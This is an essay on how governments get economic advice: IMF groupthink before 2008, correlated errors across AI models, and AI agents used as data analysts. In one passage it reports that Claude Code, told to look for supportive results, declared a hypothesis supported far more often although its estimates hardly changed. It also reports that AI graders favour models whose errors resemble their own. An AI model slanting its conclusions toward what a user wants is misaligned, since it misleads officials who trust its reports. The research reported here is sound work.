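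Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents direct access to similar data on American trading. All 150 measured change over time by fitting a trend line, though the wording of the instructions may have favored that method. In the earlier project, 58 percent of the human teams had instead used the average relative change from one period to the next. The agents still disagreed a good deal. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found it had grown by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares typically found it had fallen by 4.6 percent a year.

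AI agents do not always use a narrower range of methods than human researchers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had studied with the same data. Each agent ran the analysis 20 times. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the humans. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis, but its results clustered more tightly around zero. It found a significant positive effect in 3.8 percent of its estimates, compared with 19.4 percent for a sample of the human teams.

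When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while the estimates hardly changed. IMF staff in Latvia were under similar pressure when the government wanted a milder forecast, but in that case the forecast itself changed. An official who reads only the summary of an AI analysis could miss a slanted conclusion, so it helps to check the estimates and agree beforehand on what would count as support. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise found that conclusions from the same data varied with the model and its assigned analyst persona.

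### When a narrow spread is dangerous

Thin tails are an advantage if the estimates are centered on the right value. Suppose the true multiplier is 0.5 and both human and AI estimates are centered on it. If human estimates typically miss by 0.5 and AI estimates by 0.2, a government that consults one analyst should prefer the AI.

Now suppose conditions have changed and the true multiplier is 1.5, but both groups' estimates still center on 0.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 2 in 100 human analysts will report 1.5 or more, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million AI analysts. The AI estimates would also look more trustworthy because they agree so closely.

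But a few high estimates do not help much by themselves. In the same example, 2 in 100 human analysts would report a multiplier of −0.5 or less, and a minister looking only at the numbers could not tell which outliers to believe. Most unusual results are probably mistakes. An outlier becomes useful when its author can explain why it differs (for instance, because interest rates are near zero) and someone can check that explanation.

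AI can deliberately search for such explanations. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices behind a published study, a second reject the indefensible ones, and others run the remaining versions and check the work. They applied this to ten studies from a leading management journal, running 1,755 versions of the analyses in total. The agents reproduced every original result. The direction of the effect usually held across the alternatives, but its statistical significance often did not. For two studies, no version fully supported the published conclusion. Five of the ten studies had reported that a result was robust when their own data did not support this.

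Each reanalysis cost $28 to $96, so a finance ministry could afford to have the main studies behind a reform reanalyzed before adopting it. The ten studies were not a random sample, and Gao and Xiao warn that the agents can make mistakes. The agents did not simply repeat what the authors had written, but they judged each method by the usual standards of statistics, so they could still miss an error in those standards.

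Giving each agent a separate job helped. In an earlier experiment, Gao and Xiao showed the 150 agents the five top-rated reports, and many switched to the methods in those reports without any analytical reason. An agent given the IMF's analysis along with the data may likewise copy that analysis, so a ministry should get the agent's independent analysis before showing it the IMF's.

### What a model from 1985 would have advised

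A language model trained only on text from before 1986 would probably have recommended much of what the lenders did. Its training data would have included the Berg report's criticism of state controls in Africa, a large literature in favor of freer trade, and some of the dissent, including Richard Jolly's early work on protecting the poor. The data could not have included the later studies of how often governments abandoned programs, or how far growth fell short of the projections. The model's answer on the financing gap might have depended on whether it drew more on the World Bank's documents or on academic journals.

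Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1985 is a poor test, because its training text includes what happened afterward. Imitating the period is also difficult. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in that style. Further training on old texts produced passages that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that researchers may have to train a model on period text from the start.

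Several groups have built language models whose knowledge ends in the early twentieth century. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. Its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another model, whose knowledge ends in 1913.

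The survey in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) includes no model with a stated cutoff date near 1985. One family covers 1913 to 1946, and another, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. These models are also much weaker than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues considered ChronoGPT for their finance experiment but found it could not correctly define a bid–ask spread, the difference between the prices at which traders will buy and sell. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of the 1930 model scored 23 percent on knowledge questions, compared with 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Bad advice from such a model could reflect the economics of its time or just a lack of ability.

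A fair test would need a second model of the same size, trained with the same computing power on modern text, so that only the training text differed. The talkie team has built such a model to compare with its 1930 model. The weakness may also become less of a problem, since *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that, in a series of models with monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, larger models and more text narrow the gap with ordinary models.

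With a capable enough pair of models, researchers could ask both what Senegal should have done about its deficit. They would learn even more by giving the 1985 model the aid and investment figures up to that year, which span about two-thirds of the years in Easterly's test of the financing gap. If the model noticed that aid was not raising investment as the formula predicted, that would be good evidence that an AI adviser can correct an assumption it learned in training. If it just used the formula to calculate how much aid Senegal needed, it would have made the same mistake as the World Bank's economists.

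## Groupthink inside the IMF

World Bank economists kept using the financing-gap formula long after academic economists had abandoned it, and IMF staff often corrected their growth forecasts without correcting the multipliers behind them. Errors like these can last for years if the people who notice them say nothing or are ignored. A forecast approved by ten economists deserves more trust than one economist's forecast only if some of the ten would have objected to a bad forecast.

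### How to tell groupthink from honest agreement

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink from studies of American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In groupthink, a close-knit group leaves its shared assumptions unquestioned. But agreement alone is not a sign of groupthink, since experts may agree because they have all examined the evidence and it points one way.

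Groupthink differs from honest agreement in how the group treats doubt. If the agreement is honest, members should give the same answer in an anonymous survey as in a meeting and be able to explain why they rejected the main objections. Under groupthink, some members keep their doubts to themselves, and the group overlooks contrary evidence it already has. Suppose three of ten economists doubt a forecast but do not say so. Their director sees ten supporters instead of seven and has little reason to look for a problem.

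### What the IMF said before the 2008 crisis

The most detailed evidence comes from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). It covers the IMF's surveillance, or regular monitoring of member economies, from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators focused on the rich countries where the crisis began. These countries were not borrowing from the IMF, so the findings are only indirect evidence about adjustment programs. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the growing risks and warned its members, and did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis.

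The IMF gave little warning of the global financial crisis. In April 2007 it wrote in its main forecasting report that world growth would "continue to be strong" and that risks had declined. It mentioned many of the dangers in a companion report on financial markets, but gave no sense of their scale and surrounded them with reassurance. It warned much more loudly that the dollar might collapse, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

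IMF staff praised light regulation in the United States and recommended the American and British approach to other rich countries. They told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more and pointed out to Canada that its cautious banks earned less than American ones. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, some of the "impediments" the IMF wanted these countries to remove helped protect them from the crisis. Iceland's banks were about as large as its economy in 2003 and nearly ten times as large a few years later, but the IMF called the country's prospects "enviable" in its 2007 report.

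Some people inside the IMF saw the danger. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to one another. The speech was on the IMF's website, but it didn't influence the IMF's work program or later reports. In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts described a possible systemic crisis, and nobody followed that up either. Most internal reviewers and many members of the Executive Board also doubted a 2006 claim that financial innovation had made banks more resilient. Such doubts rarely changed the IMF's main message.

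### Why the warnings went nowhere

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on groupthink. The staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists who mostly believed that markets would keep banks in check and that rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. The models they respected most included money and asset markets only in a rudimentary way. In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, admitted that until recently he had considered banks and other financial intermediaries relatively unimportant to booms and recessions.

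Staff also showed confirmation bias, overlooking evidence that did not fit their expectations. They advised the United States to reduce its budget deficit so that it would borrow less from abroad. In 2006 another IMF department found that the country's external deficit closely followed household saving and investment and had little to do with the budget. Staff kept giving the same advice and paid little attention to household borrowing.

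The IMF was also too deferential to rich countries. The evaluators found that IMF staff were "sometimes in awe of" these countries' central banks, which had many well-qualified economists and confidential data on individual banks. The IMF was in much the same position as a finance minister who cannot check the IMF's forecasts, and it too relied on the adviser's reputation instead.

The IMF's internal organization made groupthink worse. Almost half of the economists in the regional departments seldom or never used the IMF's own report on financial stability. Other departments usually reviewed a document after its authors had settled on their views, so the reviews led to only minor changes. Several senior staff thought strong dissent could "ruin one's career." Others expected management to side with a powerful government if they criticized its policies.

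### Ignored data and unpunished errors

More data would probably not have solved the problem. The evaluators point out that staff ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, household debt and risky financial products. In April 2008 the IMF estimated, without access to any new data, that financial losses could reach $1 trillion.

In their published response, IMF staff objected that missing data had severely hampered their analysis. They could not see how banks were connected or what risks lay outside their balance sheets, so they could not tell whether new financial products were spreading risk or concentrating it. This is a fair explanation for their uncertainty, but it does not justify the confidence with which they called the financial system sound.

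The IMF's work on emerging economies supports the evaluators. In 2001, after a series of crises, it began a regular exercise to find the emerging economies most at risk. In September 2007 the exercise rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program as moderately or highly vulnerable. This is only modest evidence of skill, because an exercise that flagged nearly every country would have done the same. Some senior staff and Board members had suggested including rich countries as early as 2003–04, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff later said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments. When staff tried the new version on data from 2006, it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risks, but they had designed it knowing what had happened.

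Staff also told the evaluators that nobody was penalized for a wrong assessment if it agreed with the IMF's prevailing view. Suppose an economist loses 5 points of reputation for an unnecessary warning, gains 10 for a correct one, and loses nothing by staying silent. Warning is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis is above one in three. If the economist also lost 20 points for missing a crisis, warning would be worthwhile at any chance above one in seven.

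The second rule would also produce more false alarms. When the chance of a crisis is one in seven, six out of seven warnings will be wrong. IMF staff raised this problem when the evaluators recommended putting more emphasis on risks. They feared that economists would list every possible danger as a formality, and that governments would stop paying attention.

### Pressure on the IMF's researchers

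The evaluators also examined the IMF's research between 1999 and 2008. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Survey Evidence* reports that 774 of the 1,279 economists on the staff answered a questionnaire in early 2010. Of these, 62 percent said they had somewhat or very frequently felt that their research and its conclusions had to align with IMF views. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the others had felt this pressure, those who reported it would still make up more than a third of all the economists on the staff.

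People who didn't study rich countries' banks also reported the pressure. In the Fiscal Affairs Department, which specializes in budget policy, 77 percent reported it, as did 60 percent in the regional departments, which design loan programs.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Conclusions and Recommendations* reports that the policy advice in some IMF publications did not follow from the research in them. Some pressure to be consistent is understandable, since the IMF advises almost every government in the world and a finance ministry would be confused if two IMF papers gave it opposite recommendations. But in the IMF's *Staff Response*, the staff agreed that it would be troubling if researchers felt they had to "toe a line or tilt empirical results." The Executive Board called the perception of slanted research worrisome, according to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2011).

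Officials from member countries had similar doubts. In a separate survey, 45 percent of them disagreed that IMF research was open to alternative perspectives and free of preset policy prescriptions, as did 43 percent of the staff. The research had most influence on policy in the low-income countries eligible for the IMF's cheap loans, where 80 percent of officials considered it better than their own institution's work. These governments were the most inclined to defer to the research but had little part in producing it. Only about 15 percent of their officials said they had frequently collaborated on it.

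In *Groupthink at the IMF?* (Duck of Minerva, 2011), the political scientist Catherine Weaver argues that staff at institutions like the IMF conform because they are pressed to keep to the official message, not because they all think alike. She gives two examples from the World Bank. In its 1993 report on East Asia's rapid growth, a finding about the importance of government intervention gradually gave way to a more market-friendly one. Ravi Kanbur later resigned as lead author of a report on poverty, apparently in protest at internal censorship. If Weaver is right, hiring people with different backgrounds will not help much unless the institution also changes how it treats them.

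### Shared training and loan size

Political scientists have also tried to measure how similar IMF staff and borrowing governments were. One measure uses old IMF telephone directories to identify 287 people who worked in the regional departments between 1946 and 1998. It combines their education records with those of 1,173 heads of government, finance ministers and central bank governors from 44 developing countries. A graduate degree from an American or British economics department is treated as a sign of shared beliefs.

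Across 143 loans to 29 countries between 1975 and 1998, the IMF tended to lend more when both its staff and the borrower's officials had this training. The analysis measures each loan relative to the country's quota, which normally limits how much it can borrow, and accounts for the country's debts, reserves, and political and banking ties to the United States.

Stephen Nelson's *Playing Favorites* (2014) likewise concludes that the IMF treated governments better when their top economic officials shared its beliefs. Nelson assumes that the IMF's outlook was market-oriented and stable during the period, so differences in how closely governments' beliefs matched the IMF's came from the governments. The last chapter of Nelson's later book, *Implications, Extensions, and Speculations*, offers preliminary evidence that this favoritism continued after 2008.

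A degree is a crude measure of belief, since economists from the same department often disagree. The IMF may also have had a good reason to favor like-minded officials, who were more likely to carry out a program. Dollar and Svensson similarly advised lenders to look for governments that already wanted to reform.

But choosing partners this way can weaken a check on the IMF's advice. A finance minister who shares the staff's assumptions is less likely to notice when those assumptions are wrong, just as consulting several AI systems may add little if they have similar training. In the developing countries covered by the education data, fewer than a tenth of top officials had these degrees before the 1980s. The share then rose, though least in sub-Saharan Africa. This also helped borrowers, because officials with the same technical training could argue with IMF staff on more equal terms.

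### How far this applies to loan programs

The evidence on loan size comes directly from lending, as does the finding by Reinsberg and colleagues that regional staff accepted extra conditions from other departments rather than ask senior management to settle a dispute. Easterly describes a similar habit at the World Bank, where economists used the financing gap formula partly because their colleagues did. The 2010 survey is also relevant because it included the departments that design programs, but its questions were about research rather than loan negotiations.

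The economists who designed programs in the 1980s may also have suppressed doubts about them. This inference is plausible because staff in later decades worked in a similar hierarchy and complained about pressure to conform. But an economist might have sincerely believed in every condition of a program that failed. Some program errors also had other causes, such as the bargaining that contributed to growth optimism.

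One of the causes found in 2011 probably does not apply to loan programs at all. Staff were afraid to challenge the United States or the United Kingdom, but they were more comfortable giving blunt advice to smaller and poorer countries. A borrower usually had more reason to fear the IMF than the other way around. Any groupthink in loan programs would have come from shared assumptions and pressure within the IMF, and the borrower was badly placed to correct it.

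### Other explanations

IMF staff replied that the word groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation." They argued that they had considered contrary views but wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence. Most financial experts had made the same mistake, despite coming from many countries and backgrounds. The people the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, the same background that had supposedly blinded the staff.

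This is a good argument against blaming the crisis on who the IMF hired. Neglected warnings are also easy to find after a disaster. Any large organization receives many warnings about things that never happen, so Rajan's speech looks better in hindsight than it could have in 2005.

But the staff's defense does not explain why nobody followed up a warning from Rajan, the IMF's own chief economist. The evaluators heard that most colleagues thought his scenario improbable, and that some resented his taking the lead on financial issues. As Rajan had argued, an unlikely disaster can still be worth investigating if it would do enough damage. Because the wider profession also failed, governments could not have corrected the IMF's error by asking economists elsewhere.

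Another explanation is political power. Biagio Bossone, an economist who contributed to the evaluation, argues in a VoxEU column that the United States dominated the IMF and helped create a worldwide belief that finance was stable. Between 2004 and 2007 the American government repeatedly refused a full IMF assessment of its financial system. But better access would not necessarily have led to better advice. The British government accepted a follow-up assessment in 2006, and the IMF concluded that British banks were among the strongest in the rich world.

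The evaluators thought political pressure mattered little, except where staff censored themselves. Staff working on the United States reported no open pressure to change their conclusions, though officials in some other large economies pushed hard for milder language. But self-censorship is hard to separate from political pressure, because an economist who drops a criticism for fear that a powerful government might complain is responding to that government's power, even if it never asks for anything.

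### What the IMF changed

Moises Schwartz, then head of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, called the problems "long-standing and difficult to solve." By early 2011 the IMF had begun several reforms. Its staff checked rich countries for signs of crisis, and it was making financial stability assessments mandatory for the most important financial centers. Departments also exchanged short policy notes before the writers had settled on their views. The IMF later proposed outside reviews of its reports on the most important economies to encourage candor. Staff opposed creating a separate risk unit, saying it would duplicate existing work.

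The results were mixed. A 2014 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF was right to call for fiscal stimulus in 2008–09 but supported budget cuts in some of the largest rich economies too soon, in 2010–11. The office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) listed isolated departments among the problems evaluators kept finding. The IMF was still reporting on its efforts to fix the recurring problems in its *High-Level Status Report to the IEO Evaluation of Fund's Recurring Issues* (2017).

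Pressure on staff also persisted. Devex's *Staffers complain of undue influence as IMF pledges safeguards* describes a later review that judged the IMF's protections against such pressure mostly robust. Ceyla Pazarbasioglu, a senior official who led the staff group on data integrity, said cases of undue influence were rare "but they do happen."

A more recent evaluation suggests that the IMF can still be slow to reconsider a policy. According to Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026), the evaluators found that the IMF kept recommending benefits only for people below a certain income while the World Bank and UN agencies increasingly supported benefits for everyone. Holding a minority view is not a sign of groupthink, and the IMF could defend its position on grounds of cost, but the evaluators also found that its approach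 had excluded significant numbers of people, particularly in countries with widespread poverty, and the IMF had not changed its advice in response.

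## Whether several AI systems count as independent advisers

A government that worries about groupthink at the IMF can look for other advisers, and with AI an official can put the same question to ten systems in a few minutes. But their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right if all ten would have made the same mistake.

### When a second opinion adds something

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how non-experts should choose between experts who disagree. He argued that additional experts on one side add support for its view only to the extent that they judge independently. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain this through Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers' agreement adds no evidence for someone who already knows the guru's opinion, however many followers there are.

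Goldman made the point with probabilities. Suppose an adviser recommends devaluation in 80 percent of the cases where it would work and in 40 percent of the cases where it would not. If a minister starts out undecided and this adviser recommends devaluation, the minister should be 67 percent confident that it will work. If a second adviser with the same record works independently and agrees, the minister should be 80 percent confident. If the second adviser just copies the first, the figure stays at 67 percent. It also stays there if the second adviser agrees with the first nine times out of ten, whether the first is right or wrong.

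Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not always true, because followers may know something about the person they follow. In an example that Alves and Posselt discuss, people who repeat a weather forecast may be poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, in which case their trust is some evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett answers a similar objection from another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey. Barnett's test is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second. When people follow a forecaster, their agreement is informative if nobody knew beforehand whether they would find the forecaster trustworthy. Once that is known, hearing them repeat the forecast adds nothing. By this test, if thirty finance ministries try out an AI model and decide to use it, their decisions are some evidence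 that the model is good, but the thirty identical forecasts they then get from it count as one.

Advisers can also depend on each other in this sense without any contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who all judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90 percent of the time. If they never misapply it, their matching verdicts are no stronger evidence than one verdict. AI models can likewise share a mistake without copying one another, since they may have learned it from the same texts.

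### The effective number of advisers

Statistics can show how much a tendency to make the same errors reduces the value of extra advisers. Suppose the forecast errors of N advisers all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they scatter. Suppose also that every pair of advisers has the same error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

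The error of the average forecast is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance therefore contains N terms equal to σ² and N(N − 1) terms equal to ρσ², all divided by N²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the advisers were independent, the variance for n of them would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent advisers:

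n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent advisers. If each typically misses next year's growth by 2 percentage points, their average will typically miss by about 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for ten independent advisers. Adding more advisers with the same correlation barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5.

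Even this can be too generous, because averaging does not remove a constant bias, such as the IMF's growth optimism, and the correlation does not capture it.

### How similar AI mistakes are

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models several times each on the same questions and recorded which answers were wrong. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of models from different families. At a correlation of 0.40, ten advisers are worth about 2.2 independent ones. A simulated betting market with ten copies of one model reached the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone. Markets with forty copies did no better than markets with five.

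Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, which tunes a model on people's ratings of answers. In one model this step raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, so a government would not want to avoid models trained this way. However, most of the models were small, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably makes models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

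Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

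Having the same maker raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered much more on Helm. When both models were wrong, two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models did. Buying from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but the most accurate systems, which a government would most want to use, are also the most alike in their mistakes. Models sold under different brands can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

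Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that level. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

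This also makes it less useful to have one AI system check another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

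### Shared errors in forecasting

Most of these tests used exam questions with known answers, which are unlike the forecasts a finance ministry needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events, using settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the events' likelihood, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

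The correlation of 0.77 partly reflects how Spiro measured errors, which was to subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast. When something happens that everyone reasonably thought unlikely, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they worked separately. Two people who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, may therefore be unfair to the models.

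Bad luck probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The combined forecast of the site's human users had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so the events were more predictable than the models' errors suggest. However, the humans had the advantage of following the news while a question was open.

Spiro also tested whether people were picking up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but both were moving toward the truth, and Spiro found no clear influence after allowing for that. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The site's users are also skilled forecasters, who are probably less likely than busy officials to defer to a chatbot.

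Across five topics, human errors before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors in their pattern. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases. Five topics are very few, but if Spiro is right, an AI adviser is not fully independent of the human experts it learned from.

### How much depends on the baseline

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems so alike that they amount to one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that estimates of monoculture depend heavily on how much one expects independent models to agree. Independent models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as students who have never met tend to get the same hard exam questions wrong. When Jo and colleagues reanalyzed two leaderboards, accounting for each question's difficulty,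 the agreement beyond what they would expect from independent models shrank sharply, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions in a blind spot that every model shares will look hard. On Helm, OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analyzed alone, and their similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the similarity did not show in the data. On Hugging Face, the models clustered by family and contributor rather than by skill, which they take as a sign of some real monoculture.

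Goel and colleagues had checked for this problem and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The two teams have not settled the disagreement. The choice of baseline also affects other work, such as Gorecki and Hardt's 2025 study of whether AI models show monoculture or its opposite, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models decide the same case differently.

For a minister deciding whether to consult a fifth AI system, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because it is mostly about why models fail together. If a question is too hard for every model, averaging their answers will not help. The baseline matters more when comparing AI systems with people, because human experts also fail together on hard questions, as most did before the 2008 crisis.

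### What makes advisers more independent

Running the same model many times adds very little. Raising its temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, reduces the correlation between its errors. In one of Begin and colleagues' tests, a high temperature cut the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70 percent to 62 percent. Randomness makes errors less alike partly by adding new ones, so a low correlation is not useful by itself.

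Giving copies of a model different personas makes them more independent. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no clear change in accuracy. But the ten personas were equivalent to only about two independent advisers, because they all relied on the same training. A report signed by ten AI "experts" can therefore look much better supported than it is. In the same tests, having a model revise its own answers lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points after three rounds.

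Assigning a position can be useful for a different reason. *Value of independence between experts* argues for expert groups with a wide range of relevant skills and knowledge, because more critical viewpoints make a group less likely to accept a false conclusion. A ministry could tell one system to make the best case against a planned budget cut. The system might raise an objection that officials could check for themselves, though its opposition would not be evidence against the cut, because it was told to oppose the cut.

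Consulting several AI systems is likely to help most when they use different evidence and methods. In 2010, five models asked for the fiscal multiplier might all have given the same textbook figure. A ministry could have learned more by having one system compare past forecasts with results, another study tax receipts, and a third look at countries that had cut spending when their central banks could not lower interest rates. Even these separate analyses could all have been wrong if they relied on the same bad data, such as Greece's deficit figures.

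A less accurate adviser can be the better choice for a second opinion. Suppose a ministry's main system typically misses growth by 2 percentage points. A second system from the same maker is just as accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first system's. A cruder method typically misses by 2.5 points, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the main system's. Averaging the two similar systems gives a typical miss of about 1.9 points, while averaging the main system with the cruder method gives about 1.75. A ministry can estimate these correlations by testing each adviser on past forecasts, though it would need many of them.

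### When everyone chooses the best system

Users can all end up worse off even when each of them chooses sensibly. Begin and colleagues credit the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with proving in 2021 that collective decisions can get worse when users converge on one algorithm.

The problem is easiest to see in hiring. Suppose two firms each hire one person from a large pool. One candidate is worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and the others are worth nothing extra. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own staff recognize the outstanding candidate half the time, independently of the other firm's staff. An algorithm available to both firms recognizes the candidate 70 percent of the time. The table shows each firm's average gain.

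| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5 | 35 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gains 35 on average, compared with 37.5 when both rely on their staff. Between them, the two staffs find the outstanding candidate 75 percent of the time, while the shared algorithm does so 70 percent of the time.

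The loss in this example is small. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm can only be modest when firms choose rationally whether to adopt a common tool. A shared system can even do better than separate ones if its builders pool information by combining many different algorithms. A common adviser built on a single model still has the weakness shown in this example.

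Countries often sell in the same markets. If an AI system advises one cocoa exporter to grow more cocoa, that country may earn more, but if the system gives ten exporters the same advice, the price may fall for all of them.

### Many governments, few systems

Suppose fifty governments each have a 10 percent chance of getting bad advice on budget cuts. If their advisers are independent, an average of five governments will be misled, and there is almost no chance that all fifty will be. If they all rely on one AI system, the average is still five, but there is a 10 percent chance that all fifty will be misled. The resulting recessions would make one another worse, because each country would buy less from the others.

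Dozens of borrowers were already exposed to the same errors because they all relied on the IMF. AI could reduce that risk by giving a finance ministry a cheap second opinion, or increase it if countries that never borrowed from the IMF start relying on the same few models.

Shared advice can spread both good policies and mistakes quickly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects in a simulated financial market. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices moved closer to an asset's true value as more of them joined. When every trader read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of traders acting at random. If many governments' AI systems search the same websites, one convincing false report could mislead them all.

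Similar systems can also shut the same people out everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with less than 1 percent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been weak. A country seeking a loan could face the same problem if every lender used a similar model to judge its finances, since the other lenders would probably repeat one lender's mistake.

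Shared mistakes are also harder to discover. Kuruc could estimate the effect of IMF rescues only because some countries in similar crises had not received one. If every government followed the same advice on budget cuts, researchers would have no such comparison and could mistake the effects of bad advice for bad luck.

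## What the programs cost people, and why their experience changed little

People who live under a policy can notice a mistake that all the expert advisers share, because they see the clinic close or the price of bread go up. But they usually can't tell whether the program or the crisis before it is to blame. Measuring the harm from programs therefore requires the same kind of comparison as measuring their effect on growth, and researchers disagree for many of the same reasons. The growth studies don't show how much poor people were harmed, since the average effect could be close to zero even if poor people lost a lot and everyone else gained.

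### Weaker recoveries and milder recessions for the poor

In *IMF and World Bank Structural Adjustment Programs and Poverty*, Easterly (2003) asked whether adjustment loans changed how much poor people gain from growth. He used household surveys from 65 developing countries to compare poverty rates at the start and end of 155 periods, which typically lasted three years. He counted people as poor if they lived on less than $2 a day.

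On average, when incomes grew by 1 percent, the poverty rate fell by about 2 percent, for example from 40 percent of the population to 39.2 percent. Economists call this ratio the growth elasticity of poverty. It was lower in unequal countries, where poor people get a small share of any new income. It was also about two points lower for each additional adjustment loan a year. The table shows this elasticity, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it.

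| Adjustment loans | Gini of 30 | Gini of 45 | Gini of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| One every two years | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| One a year | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

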